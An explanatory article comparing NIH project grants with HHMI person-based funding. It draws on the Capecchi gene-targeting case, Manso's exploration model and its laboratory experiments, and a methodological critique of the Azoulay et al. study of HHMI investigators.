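# Funding People or Projects in Science: The Evidence on Breakthrough Research

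## What does it mean to fund a person rather than a project?

In project-based funding, the funder judges and pays for a proposed piece of work with stated aims, while in person-based funding, the funder judges mainly the researcher, who may then change topics without asking. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, relies mainly on project grants. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private nonprofit, funds people. It employs close to 300 biologists and physician-scientists, known as investigators, who keep their laboratories at universities across the country.

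The choice may affect how often science produces breakthroughs. A researcher who has promised results on a fixed plan has a reason to pick a plan that will probably work, while one with secure support can risk one that probably won't. But a panel that reads a detailed plan can spot a flaw before anyone spends money on it, and a funder that chooses people may end up backing those who are already famous. Economists have tried to measure the difference, most prominently by comparing HHMI investigators with similar scientists on NIH grants. The HHMI group produced more of the most highly cited papers and also more flops.

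### The 1980 gene-targeting application

In the late 1970s Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, was injecting DNA into the nuclei of living cells with very fine glass needles. About one cell in three took up the DNA in working form. When he injected many copies of the same segment, the cell joined them end to end, all facing the same way. His laboratory showed that the cell did this by homologous recombination, in which two matching stretches of DNA break and rejoin with each other precisely. If the same process also worked between an injected segment and the matching gene in the cell's own chromosome, biologists could alter any gene they chose in a living cell, a technique now called gene targeting.

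Capecchi applied to NIH in 1980 for a grant covering three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work and advised him to drop the third, gene targeting. Capecchi recalled in *Gene Targeting* that they thought the injected DNA had very little chance of ever pairing with the matching sequence in the genome, so the experiments were not worth doing. He did them anyway, diverting money from his other projects and using a setup that could detect even very rare successes. By 1984 he was confident that the method worked in cultured cells. He applied to NIH again, and the new critique began, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice". Three years later his laboratory disrupted a chosen gene in mouse embryonic stem cells, which made it possible to breed mice with a specific gene knocked out. Capecchi shared the 2007 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine with Martin Evans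 and Oliver Smithies (HHMI, 2007).

People often tell this as the story of a rejected grant. Sample, in a profile for the University of Utah's magazine, wrote that the experiments began despite NIH's refusal to fund the work. Capecchi himself says more narrowly that reviewers rejected one part of the application. *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), a study of HHMI by the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, opens with the case and reports that NIH funded the grant as a whole but strongly recommended leaving gene targeting out. On that account, a project grant did pay for the discovery, though NIH awarded it for unrelated reasons. The grant was loose enough that Capecchi could ignore the panel's advice, but he still faced a renewal deadline. He later called the decision a big gamble, because his NIH support would have ended if he hadn't had strong data by then.

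The reviewers were also less foolish than the anecdote makes them sound. They were right that the injected DNA would rarely land at its intended target. Capecchi later found that it did so about once for every thousand times it landed somewhere else. Their mistake was to think that this made the method useless, when a good way of picking out the rare cells would solve the problem. The case is also famous because the gamble paid off, and people usually don't hear about scientists who ignored similar advice and then lost their grants.

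### How an R01 works

The standard NIH grant for a project proposed by an investigator is known by its administrative code, R01. NIH's *Research Project (R01)* page defines the grant's purpose as supporting "a discrete, specified, circumscribed project" by a named investigator in his or her area of competence. NIH has changed its forms and scoring scales several times since 1980, but the sequence of application and review steps is much the same.

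The investigator first writes a proposal. NIH leaves the topic open for most R01s, so the idea is the scientist's own, but the application has to set out aims, methods and a budget based on the project's needs. It usually also includes preliminary data, which are early results suggesting that the idea can work. NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework* tells reviewers to judge whether the scientific background, such as earlier literature or preliminary data, justifies the study. This wording does not require preliminary data. But NIH also runs a special R01 award for early-stage investigators who want to change direction and have no preliminary data, and it would have little need for this award if ordinary panels readily funded untested ideas. A laboratory therefore tends to run its first experiments on a new idea with money it received for an older one, as Capecchi did.

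A panel of scientists then reviews the proposal. At least three members write critiques and give preliminary scores from 1 (best) to 9, according to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026). The panel normally discusses only the applications in the top half by preliminary score. After the discussion, every member votes, including those who wrote no critique, and NIH averages the votes into one overall impact score. For many applications, it also computes a percentile, which ranks the score against others.

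Since January 2025, NIH reviewers have judged applications under three headings. They score the importance of the research and the rigor and feasibility of the plan. They give no score for the applicants' expertise and resources, which they either mark as adequate or describe as lacking in specific ways. NIH's *Cheat Sheet Reviewer Guide* gives the first reviewer three to four minutes to present all this to the panel and names importance as the main driver of the overall score. NIH also instructs reviewers to consider whether the chance of a major advance makes up for doubts about whether the work can succeed, a question that would have applied to gene targeting in 1980.

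After the panel's review, staff at the relevant NIH institute weigh the score, percentile and written critiques against the institute's priorities, and the institute's leadership decides whether to fund the proposal. An award runs for one to five yearly budget periods, usually three to five. DrugMonkey's blog post *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (2026) put the overall success rate at about 13% in fiscal year 2025, down from about 20% in recent years, and attributed much of the drop to NIH's practice of paying several years of a grant up front. The percentile at which NIH funded nearly every application fell from roughly the ninth to the fourth, which leaves little room for a proposal that divides its panel. The Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) found that the number of research project grants fell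 in fiscal 2025 and again in fiscal 2026.

An investigator who wants funding beyond the award period has to compete again. NIAID, the NIH institute for allergy and infectious diseases, advises holders of an ordinary R01 that they can either apply for renewal or submit the next stage of the work as a new application. In a renewal, reviewers also evaluate the laboratory's progress during the last period. A scientist who loses may revise and resubmit, but the project's money stops when the grant runs out unless the university covers the gap.

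### How an HHMI appointment works

Most of the evidence on HHMI concerns scientists it appointed in the 1990s, when a university or medical school had to nominate candidates for HHMI to consider them. According to Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, HHMI described its approach as funding "people, not projects" and appointed each investigator for about five years. Investigators stayed at their universities but went onto HHMI's payroll, and they could switch to another line of research without submitting a new proposal. Near the end of the term, a group of eminent scientists reviewed the investigator's work and gave detailed comments. HHMI was comparatively lenient at the first review. If it decided against renewal, it phased out its support over about two years, which gave the laboratory time to look for other grants.

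An HHMI appointment now lasts seven years, and investigators can renew it any number of times if each review goes well, according to the institute. HHMI's scientific leadership decides on renewals based on a panel's assessment, according to UT Dallas' *Investigator Program* page. The institute pays the investigator's full salary, benefits and research budget, and takes separate requests for expensive equipment. HHMI estimated that each investigator it appointed in 2024 would receive roughly $11 million over the seven years, or nearly $1.6 million a year. A single R01 grant typically provides several hundred thousand dollars a year.

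Scientists now apply to the HHMI Investigator Program themselves, because by 2019 HHMI had dropped both institutional nomination and any limit on applicants from one institution, according to eCALS's *Howard Hughes Medical Institute Investigator Program competition now open* (2019), a notice to faculty at the University of Wisconsin. Applicants must have held their first independent faculty position for at least seven years, and HHMI sets no upper limit on career stage. UC Davis Health's *HHMI Competitions* page lists one competition every five years, with the next application window open from September 28, 2027 to March 7, 2028. A scientist who misses that window, or who has a new idea the year after, must wait years for the next one, whereas NIH takes R01 applications several times a year.

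### The features that travel together

An HHMI appointment differs from an R01 in at least six ways at once.

| Feature | NIH R01 | HHMI investigator |
|---|---|---|
| What the funder selects | A project with stated aims | A scientist |
| Length | One to five years, usually three to five | About five years in the 1990s, seven now |
| Size | The costs of one project | Salary, benefits and a research budget for the laboratory |
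| Renewal | Open competition with other applications | Review of the investigator, lenient the first time in the 1990s |
| Feedback | Written critiques from three reviewers | Detailed comments from eminent scientists in the 1990s |
| If renewal fails | Support ends with the grant | About two years of tapering support in the 1990s |

These features can be separated. A funder could pay for a defined project over seven years, or choose people and fund them for only two. It could add a soft landing to an ordinary project grant at modest cost. So when HHMI investigators do something that R01 holders don't, a funder cannot tell from the comparison alone which of the six rows is responsible. The extra money might explain part of the difference, since a laboratory with a larger budget can run a risky experiment alongside several safe ones. The extra two years might also contribute, as might knowing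 that a bad first term would not close the laboratory. A funder that copied only the first row, choosing people but reviewing them strictly every three years, could lose whatever made the HHMI program work.

These features also change over time, and feedback is the clearest recent example. R01 applicants whose proposals were discussed used to receive a written summary of what the panel had said. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) extended changes that the agency had made after the 2025 government shutdown, citing an unprecedented number of applications. Most panels now discuss 30–35% of applications. Applicants still receive the three written critiques, but bullet points and a sentence on how far the panel agreed replace the narrative summary. In August 2026, NIH also proposed to withhold overall scores and percentiles from applicants and its own program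 staff, and to report only whether an application was "most competitive", "competitive" or "not discussed". If NIH adopts this proposal, scientists who narrowly miss funding will know less about how close they came.

### A scale between two poles

Neither program funds purely people or purely projects. NIH reviewers have always weighed the applicant. Until 2025 they scored the investigator separately, alongside significance, innovation, approach and environment, and a famous name could easily raise the other scores. NIH replaced the investigator score with the adequate-or-not judgment partly to reduce the influence of general reputation, which made the R01 more project-based. Renewal decisions depend more on the person, because judging progress in the last period largely means judging the scientist and the laboratory. A scientist who holds several R01s at once also has some of the freedom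 of an HHMI investigator, since a failure in one project does not end the others.

HHMI also considers what applicants plan to do, asking them to describe their past, current and planned research. For the 2013 competition it also asked for a curriculum vitae, a complete bibliography and a list of current research support. The two systems are closely connected, because many successful candidates had built their records on NIH project grants. HHMI was therefore choosing among scientists whom NIH panels had already screened.

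Capecchi belongs in both columns. HHMI appointed him in 1988, by which time he had shown that gene targeting worked in mouse stem cells.

### How studies measure breakthroughs

Comparing the two models requires some way of counting breakthroughs, and researchers have used several, each with a known fault.

Citations are the most common measure of a paper's impact. Raw counts are misleading because papers in cell biology collect far more citations than papers in mathematics, and older papers have had more time to collect them. Studies therefore rank each paper against others from the same field and year, and call it high-impact if it falls in the top 5% or the top 1%. Unusual work, however, tends to collect citations slowly. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias Against Novelty in Science*, followed papers from 2001 and measured their novelty by how far their reference lists paired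 journals that no earlier paper had paired. Over fifteen years, the most novel papers were more likely than others to reach the top 1% of their field, but they had no such advantage in the first three years. An evaluation that stops counting after three years will therefore undervalue the work that a funder of bold research hopes to get.

Novelty can be measured without the wait, from what a paper contains when it appears. In biomedicine, the US National Library of Medicine tags papers with subject headings from a standard vocabulary. Analysts can calculate how recently those headings came into use, or how much the headings on a scientist's new papers overlap with those on the old ones. Other measures are based on rare combinations of words or of cited journals. All of these detect unusual work, but work may be unusual because it is pointless. A study that finds more novelty under one kind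 of funding shows that scientists moved into less familiar areas, but it needs another measure to show that they discovered anything there.

Disruption measures use citations in a different way. They look at whether later authors who cite a paper also cite the earlier work it was built on. If they mostly stop citing the earlier work, the paper has presumably replaced it. The usual index is

D = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

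where A is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and C is the number that cite the references but not the paper. The index runs from −1 to 1. With A = 60, B = 20 and C = 20, it comes to 0.4. The result depends heavily on how complete the reference data are. If a database has failed to record any of a paper's references, B and C are both zero, and a single citation gives the paper a perfect score of 1.

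Some studies have experts rate the research instead. Specialists can recognize an important result that few people have cited yet, or see that a much-cited paper merely describes a convenient method. But they disagree with each other, and their time is expensive, so samples tend to be small. In its August 2026 notice, NIH described its panels' scores as "estimates with imperfect discriminative ability". Those scores are for proposals, which are harder to judge than finished work. For finished work, the problem is more often hindsight, because a rater who knows that a paper made someone famous can hardly ignore that.

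Prizes are the hardest measure to use, although they are the easiest to explain. Very few are awarded, and they come late. Capecchi received his Nobel 27 years after he submitted a grant application whose reviewers told him to drop the idea behind it. Prizes are also easy to credit to the wrong funder. HHMI counts more than 30 Nobel laureates among its current and former investigators, including Capecchi, but he took the decisive risk on an NIH project grant eight years before HHMI hired him.

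## Why might tolerance of early failure produce bolder research?

Most scientists whose funding depends on early results, as Capecchi's did, have good reason to do safer work. Gustavo Manso, a co-author of the HHMI study, worked out what a funder would have to offer to change that. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso 2011) is mainly about company managers and entrepreneurs, though he also used his results to explain academic tenure. He studied the choice between exploration (trying an untested approach) and exploitation (using one known to work).

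### Two methods and two periods

Manso's model has a worker and an employer, who can stand for a scientist and a funder. The scientist works for two periods and can use either a known method or a new one in each. Everyone knows how often the known method succeeds. The new method is less likely to succeed on the first try, but if it does, it becomes more likely to succeed than the known method in the second period. The scientist can also shirk, which takes no effort and succeeds least often. The funder sees whether each period's work succeeded but not which option the scientist chose.

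Suppose that the known method succeeds half the time. The new method has a 35% chance of being one that always works and a 65% chance of being one that never does, so a single trial settles the matter. A scientist who uses the known method twice can expect 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 successes. A scientist who starts with the new method, keeps it if it works and otherwise goes back to the known one can expect

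0.35 + 0.35 + (0.65 × 0.5) = 1.025

Starting with the new method lowers the expected number of successes by 0.15 in the first period. It raises the number by 0.175 in the second, because 35% of the time the scientist now has a sure success instead of an even chance.

Now suppose that the funder stops paying after one failure. Starting with the new method yields 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70 expected successes, and the known method yields 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75. A scientist who wants as many successes as possible now chooses the known method, although the new one is as promising as before. The new method is more likely to fail in the first period, and a scientist who loses funding after that failure can't go back to the known method in the second.

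With secure funding, the new method is worth trying first if it has at least a one-in-three chance of working. If one failure ends the funding, the chance must be at least three in eight, so the stricter rule changes the decision only for the narrow range of ideas between those odds. Over seven periods, the required chance falls to one in eight with secure funding and about one in seven if the first failure ends it. In this example, at least, a funder would encourage more exploration by lengthening the grant than by forgiving failure.

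### The cheapest way to pay for exploration

New methods often take more effort too, and the funder has to compensate for that. In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) used the same odds in a laboratory game about prospecting for gold. A success produced 100 gold nuggets for the employer. Each use of the known method cost the worker 0.25 nuggets, each use of the new one cost 0.75, and staying at home cost nothing and produced nothing. If the employer paid a fixed share of every success, that share would have to be 27% to make exploration worthwhile for the worker, because exploring adds 0.025 expected successes and costs the worker 0.675 nuggets more.

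Manso looked for the cheapest set of payments that would work. The funder can make each payment depend on the whole sequence of results, but no payment can be negative. With the costs and odds of the gold game, his formulas give these totals:

| Results in the two periods | Payment that gets exploitation | Payment that gets exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 1.0 nugget | 6.4 nuggets |
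| Success, failure | 0.5 | 0 |
| Failure, success | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Failure, failure | 0 | 0 |

To get exploitation, the funder pays half a nugget for every success. To get exploration, it pays nothing for an early success, since the known method is more likely to produce one. It pays a lot for two successes in a row, which an explorer achieves 35% of the time and someone who stays with the known method achieves 25% of the time. For a success after a failure, it pays just enough to keep the scientist working. These payments average 2.4 nuggets, compared with almost 28 under the fixed share. They also depend on the order of results, so a scientist who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

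Manso describes the best scheme as one with tolerance "(or even reward)" for early failure, but the reward applies only in some cases. Suppose the known method works 80% of the time and the new one has a 70% chance of always working. An early failure is then 1.5 times as likely if the scientist tried the new method, while two successes are only about 1.1 times as likely. Early failure is therefore better evidence of exploration, so if the known method is tempting enough, the cheapest scheme includes a payment for early failure. The funder must still offer more for later success, or the scientist could collect the payment by doing nothing.

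All of this requires the funder to keep its promises. A funder that can commit to only one period at a time has to pay more for exploration, and sometimes no payment is enough to get it. That is the case with the gold-game figures, because the scientist uses the known method if the funder rewards early success and shirks if it rewards early failure. Short contracts are good enough for exploitation because the funder never needs to delay a reward. Manso suggests that a funder can commit itself through an explicit contract or a reputation for keeping its word.

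He finds that the threat of dismissal discourages exploration but also discourages shirking. If a scientist is mainly tempted to play safe, the funder should promise to continue after an early failure, even if it will later wish it could stop. If the main temptation is to do very little, the funder should dismiss more readily than the results alone would justify, even though it wants exploration. The argument for secure funding therefore depends on scientists being more prone to caution than to idleness. That seems a reasonable assumption for HHMI investigators, who have worked hard for years to be considered, but a funder knows less about applicants with short records.

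Feedback matters when the funder can judge the results better than the scientist can. Scientists who never learn whether the first attempt worked can't know when to go back to the known method. If they start with the new method and stay with it, they can expect 0.70 successes, compared with 1.0 from staying with the known method. In a laboratory, the scientist usually knows first whether an experiment worked, so outside comments probably help more in judging whether the result is important.

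Azoulay and colleagues chose to study HHMI because its terms resembled this scheme, with a long first term, a lenient first review and detailed comments from eminent scientists. They also reported that investigators thought their first review depended more on whether they had started uncertain new projects than on what they had achieved. If so, HHMI was partly rewarding exploration directly. Manso's model assumes funders can't do this, but he notes that a funder who can see even roughly what a scientist is doing should reward the choice to explore as well as the results.

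### Freedom to change direction

The original model always lets the scientist switch methods after the first period. In an appendix to the HHMI study, Azoulay and colleagues considered a grant that makes the scientist pick one method and use it in both periods. They call this the "specific project" approach. Under "people, not projects", the scientist can choose again after seeing the first result. The funder guarantees both periods in either case, so the scientist faces no threat of dismissal.

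In the worked example, a scientist who proposes the new method as a project can expect 0.70 successes over the two periods, because if the method fails in the first period, the scientist must still use it in the second, where it fails again. The known method yields an expected 1.0, so a scientist who cares only about success would not propose the new one. If the scientist can switch to the known method after a first failure, starting with the new method yields an expected 1.025, so the same scientist would try it.

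The appendix also allows for scientists who find one method more laborious or more enjoyable than the other. Let p be the chance that the new method succeeds at first, q the chance that it succeeds again after a success, and k the chance that the known method succeeds. Let V be the weight the scientist gives to a success and d the extra personal cost of using the new method. The scientist explores under project funding if

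(p − k)V ≥ d

and under person-based funding if

[(p − k) + p(q − k)]V ≥ (1 + p)d

The term p(q − k) is the value of what the scientist learns in the first period. Since p is smaller than k, a scientist explores under project funding only if they personally like the new method enough to outweigh its lower chance of success. Azoulay and colleagues prove that anyone who would explore under project funding would also explore under person-based funding, but that the reverse doesn't hold.

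This argument for freedom is clear, but it compares freedom with an unusually rigid grant. Few R01 holders would have to repeat a failed experiment for the rest of the award, and Capecchi moved money between projects. The more a project grant lets a scientist change plans, the smaller the advantage of person-based funding in the model. The appendix also leaves out reviewers, who might know before the work starts that the new method can't succeed.

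### The lemonade stand

Ederer and Manso tested the main idea by assigning pay schemes at random, which funders rarely do with grants. Participants at a Harvard Business School laboratory ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods. In each period they chose the stand's location and the drink's price, sugar content, lemon content and color, which allowed more than six million combinations. They then saw their profit and one piece of customer feedback. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a recipe for the business district and mentioned that he had never tried selling anywhere else. The school was the most profitable location, but participants who moved there had to change the recipe or the price substantially to earn as much as the manager had.

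One group received a fixed wage, a second received half of its profits from all 20 periods, and a third received half of its profits from only the last 10, so early failure did not reduce its pay. Two more groups were paid like the third, but the game ended early for anyone who earned less than 800 francs (the game's currency) in the first 10 periods. In one of these two groups, anyone whose game ended early would receive a severance payment of 250 francs. Participants could earn the required 800 francs without exploring.

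| Pay scheme | Participants | Choices away from the business district, periods 1–10 | Participants at the school in the final period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 60% |
| Share of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% |
| Share of late profits only | 47 | 82% | Over 80% |
| Late profits, with dismissal | 71 | 47% | 45% |
| Late profits, with dismissal and severance | 78 | 59% | 65% |

The group paid only for late profits also had the highest average profit per period, at 111 francs, compared with 102 for the fixed-wage group and 96 for the group paid throughout. Its members kept up their effort while they were unpaid. They spent about 31 seconds on each decision, the same as the group paid throughout, while people on the fixed wage spent 24 seconds and kept poorer records. The threat of dismissal eliminated the early exploration that the scheme had encouraged.

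The benefit of severance is less certain. The final-period figures leave out everyone who was dismissed, and more people were dismissed from the severance group. When Ederer and Manso counted all participants at the end of period 10, the severance group's lead in finding the school was no longer statistically significant. To check whether people had taken the pay scheme as a hint about the best strategy, they also showed 70 new participants two schemes and used a die roll to determine which one applied. Of those paid for late profits, 69% finished at the school, compared with 39% of those paid a share of all profits.

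The gold-prospecting game followed the worked example exactly. Thirty people at the University of California, Los Angeles, played it under each pay scheme. When the new mountain had a 35% chance of holding gold, 24 of the 30 tried it first if only the second period counted towards their pay, compared with 9 if both periods counted. On a fixed wage, 25 stayed at home. When the chance of gold was only 5%, paying for the second period alone led 17 of the 30 to stay at home at first. The employer's expected profit was then 59 nuggets, compared with 76 when both periods counted, so tolerating early failure was expensive when the new idea was unlikely to succeed.

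These results show that the mechanism works on people, although the researchers designed both games around it. Participants could find a better location within an hour, whereas a scientist may spend five years on an idea without learning whether there was anything to find. Scientists also have their careers at stake, while the average lemonade seller took home $24. Huang (2025), in *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, registered a repeat of the lemonade experiment with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. The registry still listed it as ongoing in March 2026.

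### When nobody can see how hard a scientist works

The people who stayed at home on a fixed wage illustrate a problem central to a rival theory by the statistician Kevin Gross and the biologist Carl Bergstrom. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) starts from the fact that a scientist's career depends on a list of publications, which doesn't show hours worked or bold projects that failed. Colleagues elsewhere can't tell whether a scientist with no results took a big risk or was lazy.

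In their model, each scientist carries out one study and chooses how much effort to put in and how much risk to take. A riskier study is more likely to produce nothing publishable, but its results are more valuable on average if they are published. Scientists dislike effort and are averse to gambling with their livelihoods, but a riskier study is not in itself more unpleasant to carry out. As a community, they decide how to reward one another's results.

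If the scientific community could see how hard each scientist worked, it would pay all hard workers the same whatever they found. Scientists would then be fully insured against bad luck and could take the amount of risk that was best for science. When effort is hidden, equal pay gives scientists no reason to work, so the community must pay more for a publication than for no result. That premium penalizes scientists whose risky projects fail, and so discourages risk-taking. Very large rewards for major discoveries could offset this, but many careers would then depend on luck. Scientists would rather accept a flatter reward scheme and somewhat less adventurous science.

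In a numerical example from Gross and Bergstrom, a study with effort e and risk r, both between 0 and 1, is publishable with probability e(1 − r), and a published result is worth r on average. Expected output is therefore er(1 − r), which peaks at 0.25 with full effort and a risk of one half. Under the rewards that scientists would choose for themselves, output is about 0.203, nearly a fifth lower. A planner who put discovery first could reach 0.25 by rewarding major results more steeply, but the scientists would be worse off.

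Gross and Bergstrom disagree with Manso less than it seems. Manso also assumes that the funder can't see what the scientist does, and his solution is to wait, because a later success helps to distinguish a scientist who was exploring from one who was idle. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, each scientist does only one study, so the funder has no later results to wait for. Gross and Bergstrom acknowledge that real careers contain many projects and that a scientist can combine risky ones with safe ones. They also treat all scientists as identical, whereas a funder that selects people carefully may be able to screen out the idle. Their proof that hidden effort reduces risk-taking covers only the case where effort affects only the chance of publication. For the more realistic case, where effort also improves the published result, they rely on a second numerical example.

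Gross and Bergstrom's theory is strongest as an argument against funders that protect researchers from failure and offer nothing else. It also explains why funders request risky proposals but then ask what the applicant's last grant produced, which seems inconsistent. They argue that this may be a reasonable compromise if a funder can verify only results.

### What data could show

Manso's theory predicts that scientists on long and lenient terms will explore more. They should change topics more often and produce both more hits and more flops. HHMI investigators did produce more of both than the comparison group. Azoulay and colleagues point out that the theory does not predict better results on average, since exploration can turn out badly. The theory also implies that each of the terms matters, so exploration should fall if a funder keeps the long grant but adds a strict early review, or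 if it forgives early failure but doesn't reward later success.

Gross and Bergstrom's theory predicts that protecting scientists from failure without rewarding results will reduce their effort. It also predicts that scientists will take more risks when a failed study isn't mistaken for a lack of effort. Registered reports could help test this second prediction, because journals agree to publish these studies based on their design, before anyone knows the results. Scientists should also take more risks in fields with steeper rewards for major discoveries, although they should be less satisfied with those terms.

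The number of hits should generally rise along with the number of flops if protection mainly frees cautious scientists to explore, and fall if it mainly lets them work less. This is the clearest difference between the two explanations. Total output is a poorer guide, because bold research can also reduce the number of papers. Flops are also hard to count, because a study can include only those that reached a journal. A bold project that produced no paper looks the same in a publication database as a year of doing nothing, so researchers would need laboratory records or progress reports to tell them apart.

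## What did the comparison of Howard Hughes investigators with NIH grantees find?

Azoulay and colleagues compared the publications of HHMI investigators with those of similar biologists on NIH grants. In their preferred estimate, an HHMI appointment was associated with 39% more papers overall and 97% more papers in the top 1% by citations. Investigators also published about a third more poorly cited papers and moved further from their earlier topics.

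The study became famous for its figure on top papers, which is sometimes misquoted. In their essay *We Need a New Science of Progress*, Patrick Collison and Tyler Cowen wrote that HHMI's grants made scientists 96% more likely to produce breakthrough work. The estimate is for the number of top papers a scientist published, not the chance of making a breakthrough. José Luis Ricón, who reviewed the study in 2020 on his blog Nintil, found more than 400 citations of it but no attempt to find flaws in it. *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems*, a recent article on science philanthropy, still uses the comparison to support long-term awards to people. Azoulay himself told MIT News when the first version came out in 2009 that it was "the first word on the topic, not the last".

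### Two groups of elite biologists

The HHMI group was the 73 scientists the institute appointed in 1993, 1994 and 1995. The researchers followed each of them through 2006, at least eleven years after appointment. That was long enough for two full terms and for most of the papers to collect citations, although papers from the last few years had had less time to be cited by 2009.

The Howard Hughes investigators were far from typical NIH grantees. Each university could nominate only a few candidates. HHMI then narrowed the list, partly by favoring nominees who already had NIH funding, which it took as a sign that they could manage a laboratory. The judges also wanted evidence that nominees had become independent of their mentors, including a high-impact paper without the mentor's name on it. Comparing these scientists with ordinary R01 holders would mostly have measured how selective HHMI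 was.

They therefore chose 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes as the main comparison group. The panels that award these prizes work much like HHMI's panels and often include the same people.

Even so, the HHMI group was well ahead before joining the institute. On average, its members had published 31% more papers than the prize winners and 2.28 times as many in the top 1%, according to ratios Ricón calculated from the study's tables. They had also received 35% more NIH money. Every one of them had at least one paper in the top 5% and three in the top 25%, while some of the prize winners had none. The two groups were similar in how new their papers' subject headings were and how wide a range of journals cited them. Azoulay and colleagues regard both measures as signs of exploration, so they were somewhat reassured that the future investigators didn't already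 look more adventurous.

The researchers then trimmed both groups to make them more comparable, which left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners.

The study may exaggerate how different the two kinds of funding were. The researchers wrote that a typical R01 lasted three years. In his Nintil review, Ricón objected that fewer than 10% of R01s ran for three years or less. He attributed the three-year figure to the researchers' decision to pool grants from 1960 to 2002. If he is right, a single HHMI term in the 1990s was not much longer than many NIH grants, and the soft landing at the end was the bigger difference.

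### Adjusting for the head start

HHMI investigators were already more successful than the NIH grantees before 1995, so simply comparing the two groups after that year would have overstated HHMI's effect. The researchers used two methods to remove this earlier advantage, and their preferred estimates combine the two.

Propensity-score weighting makes the comparison group resemble the HHMI group on measured characteristics. The researchers built a statistical model that predicts each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment, called the propensity score. The model's inputs include gender, degree, type of laboratory, career age, total R01 funding to date, and the number of high-impact papers on which the scientist was the last author, a position that in biology usually goes to the head of the laboratory. Prize winners with high scores count for more in the averages.

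Under one common rule, a prize winner in the comparison group whose predicted chance of appointment was p gets a weight of p/(1 − p). Someone with an even chance counts as one person, and someone with a 10% chance counts as one ninth of a person. The weights can balance only the characteristics in the model, so they can't adjust for a brilliant interview or unpublished ideas that impressed the judges.

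Difference-in-differences compares each scientist with his or her own earlier record. The researchers compare the change in the HHMI group's output after appointment with the change in the comparison group's output over the same years. If HHMI investigators had always been twice as productive, that advantage would cancel out, even if nobody knew the reason for it. The method overstates the effect of appointment if their output was already rising faster, because it then includes a rise that would have happened anyway.

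The preferred method applies the weights and then compares the changes. Combining the two can give a very different answer from difference-in-differences alone, as these invented figures show:

| Group | Chance of appointment | Top papers a year, before | Top papers a year, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHMI investigators | Appointed | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 star prize winners | 50% | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 90 other prize winners | 10% | 0.4 | 0.5 |

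If all 100 prize winners count equally, their average rises from 0.46 to 0.53 top papers a year, or by 15%. The HHMI average rises by 50%. Since 1.50 / 1.15 = 1.30, plain difference-in-differences gives an estimated effect of appointment of 30%. With the weights, the 10 stars count for as much as the other 90 combined. The prize winners' average then falls from 0.70 to 0.65, and the estimated effect becomes 62%. The HHMI figures are the same in both calculations. The estimate roughly doubles because the weights emphasize the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI investigators, and those winners had begun to produce fewer top papers.

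The study's own estimates for papers in the top 1% are about as far apart. Plain difference-in-differences gives about 43%, less than half the preferred estimate of 97%. Ricón also noticed that the comparison group's output of top papers declines in the study's graph, and that the researchers don't explain why.

The argument for weighting is that the stars are a better guide to what HHMI investigators would have done without the appointment. But Azoulay and colleagues accept that weighting, their preferred method, is more vulnerable to trends that began before the appointment, so the 43% is the better single number for a cautious reader.

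### From a coefficient to 97%

The famous percentage comes from a coefficient of 0.678. The researchers modeled the logarithm of the expected number of papers, so the coefficient has to go through the exponential function to become a percentage:

e^0.678 − 1 = 1.97 − 1 = 0.97

This coefficient corresponds to 97% more papers in the top 1%. A coefficient of zero would mean no difference, and 0.693 would mean twice as many. The article's introduction gives 96%, which corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.673, so the difference is probably due to a rounding error.

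The coefficient has a standard error of 0.240, which gives an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.208 to 1.148, or 23% to 215% after the same conversion. The data fit a modest improvement about as well as they fit a tripling. The interval excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But the interval accounts only for chance variation among a small number of scientists, and the true effect could lie outside it if the model missed an important difference between the groups.

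The preferred estimates look like this beside the raw averages, which Ricón expressed as ratios:

| Papers | HHMI average relative to prize winners, before appointment | Same ratio for whole careers | Preferred estimate of the difference after appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.31 times | 1.46 times | 39% more |
| Top 5% | 1.76 times | 2.05 times | 55% more |
| Top 1% | 2.28 times | 2.65 times | 97% more |

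The raw ratios grow much less than the preferred estimates suggest. One reason is that the career totals include papers from before the appointment, which dilutes any later change. The preferred estimates also use the weighted comparison group, while the ratios weight all prize winners equally.

News coverage has tended to report the raw gap between HHMI investigators and the prize winners, most of which existed before HHMI appointed the investigators. MIT News, for example, said of the 2009 version that the investigators had published twice as many papers in the top 5% as the prize winners and three times as many in the top 1%.

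All three preferred estimates are positive, and they are larger for more highly cited papers. If total output rose by 39% and top-1% output by 97%, the share of papers that reached the top 1% rose by about 42%. The share that reached the top 5% rose by only about 12%. HHMI laboratories may have published more papers because they had more money and time. HHMI requires its investigators to spend 75% of their time on research, according to Ricón, and an R01 has no such rule. Extra money and time don't explain the larger share of top papers as easily, unless the best experiments are also the most expensive.

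Prestige may also have contributed a little. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang found that an HHMI appointment caused a small, short-lived rise in citations to papers the scientist had already published. The papers hadn't changed, so the extra citations must have come from the attention the appointment brought.

A few very productive people strongly influence these averages. Based on Ricón's figures, the average prize winner published about 8 papers in the top 1% over a career, and the most successful published 38. The average HHMI investigator published about 21 over a career, and the most successful published 144, roughly a tenth of the HHMI group's total. The confidence interval is wide partly because of such outliers, and a different three years of appointments might have given a noticeably different estimate.

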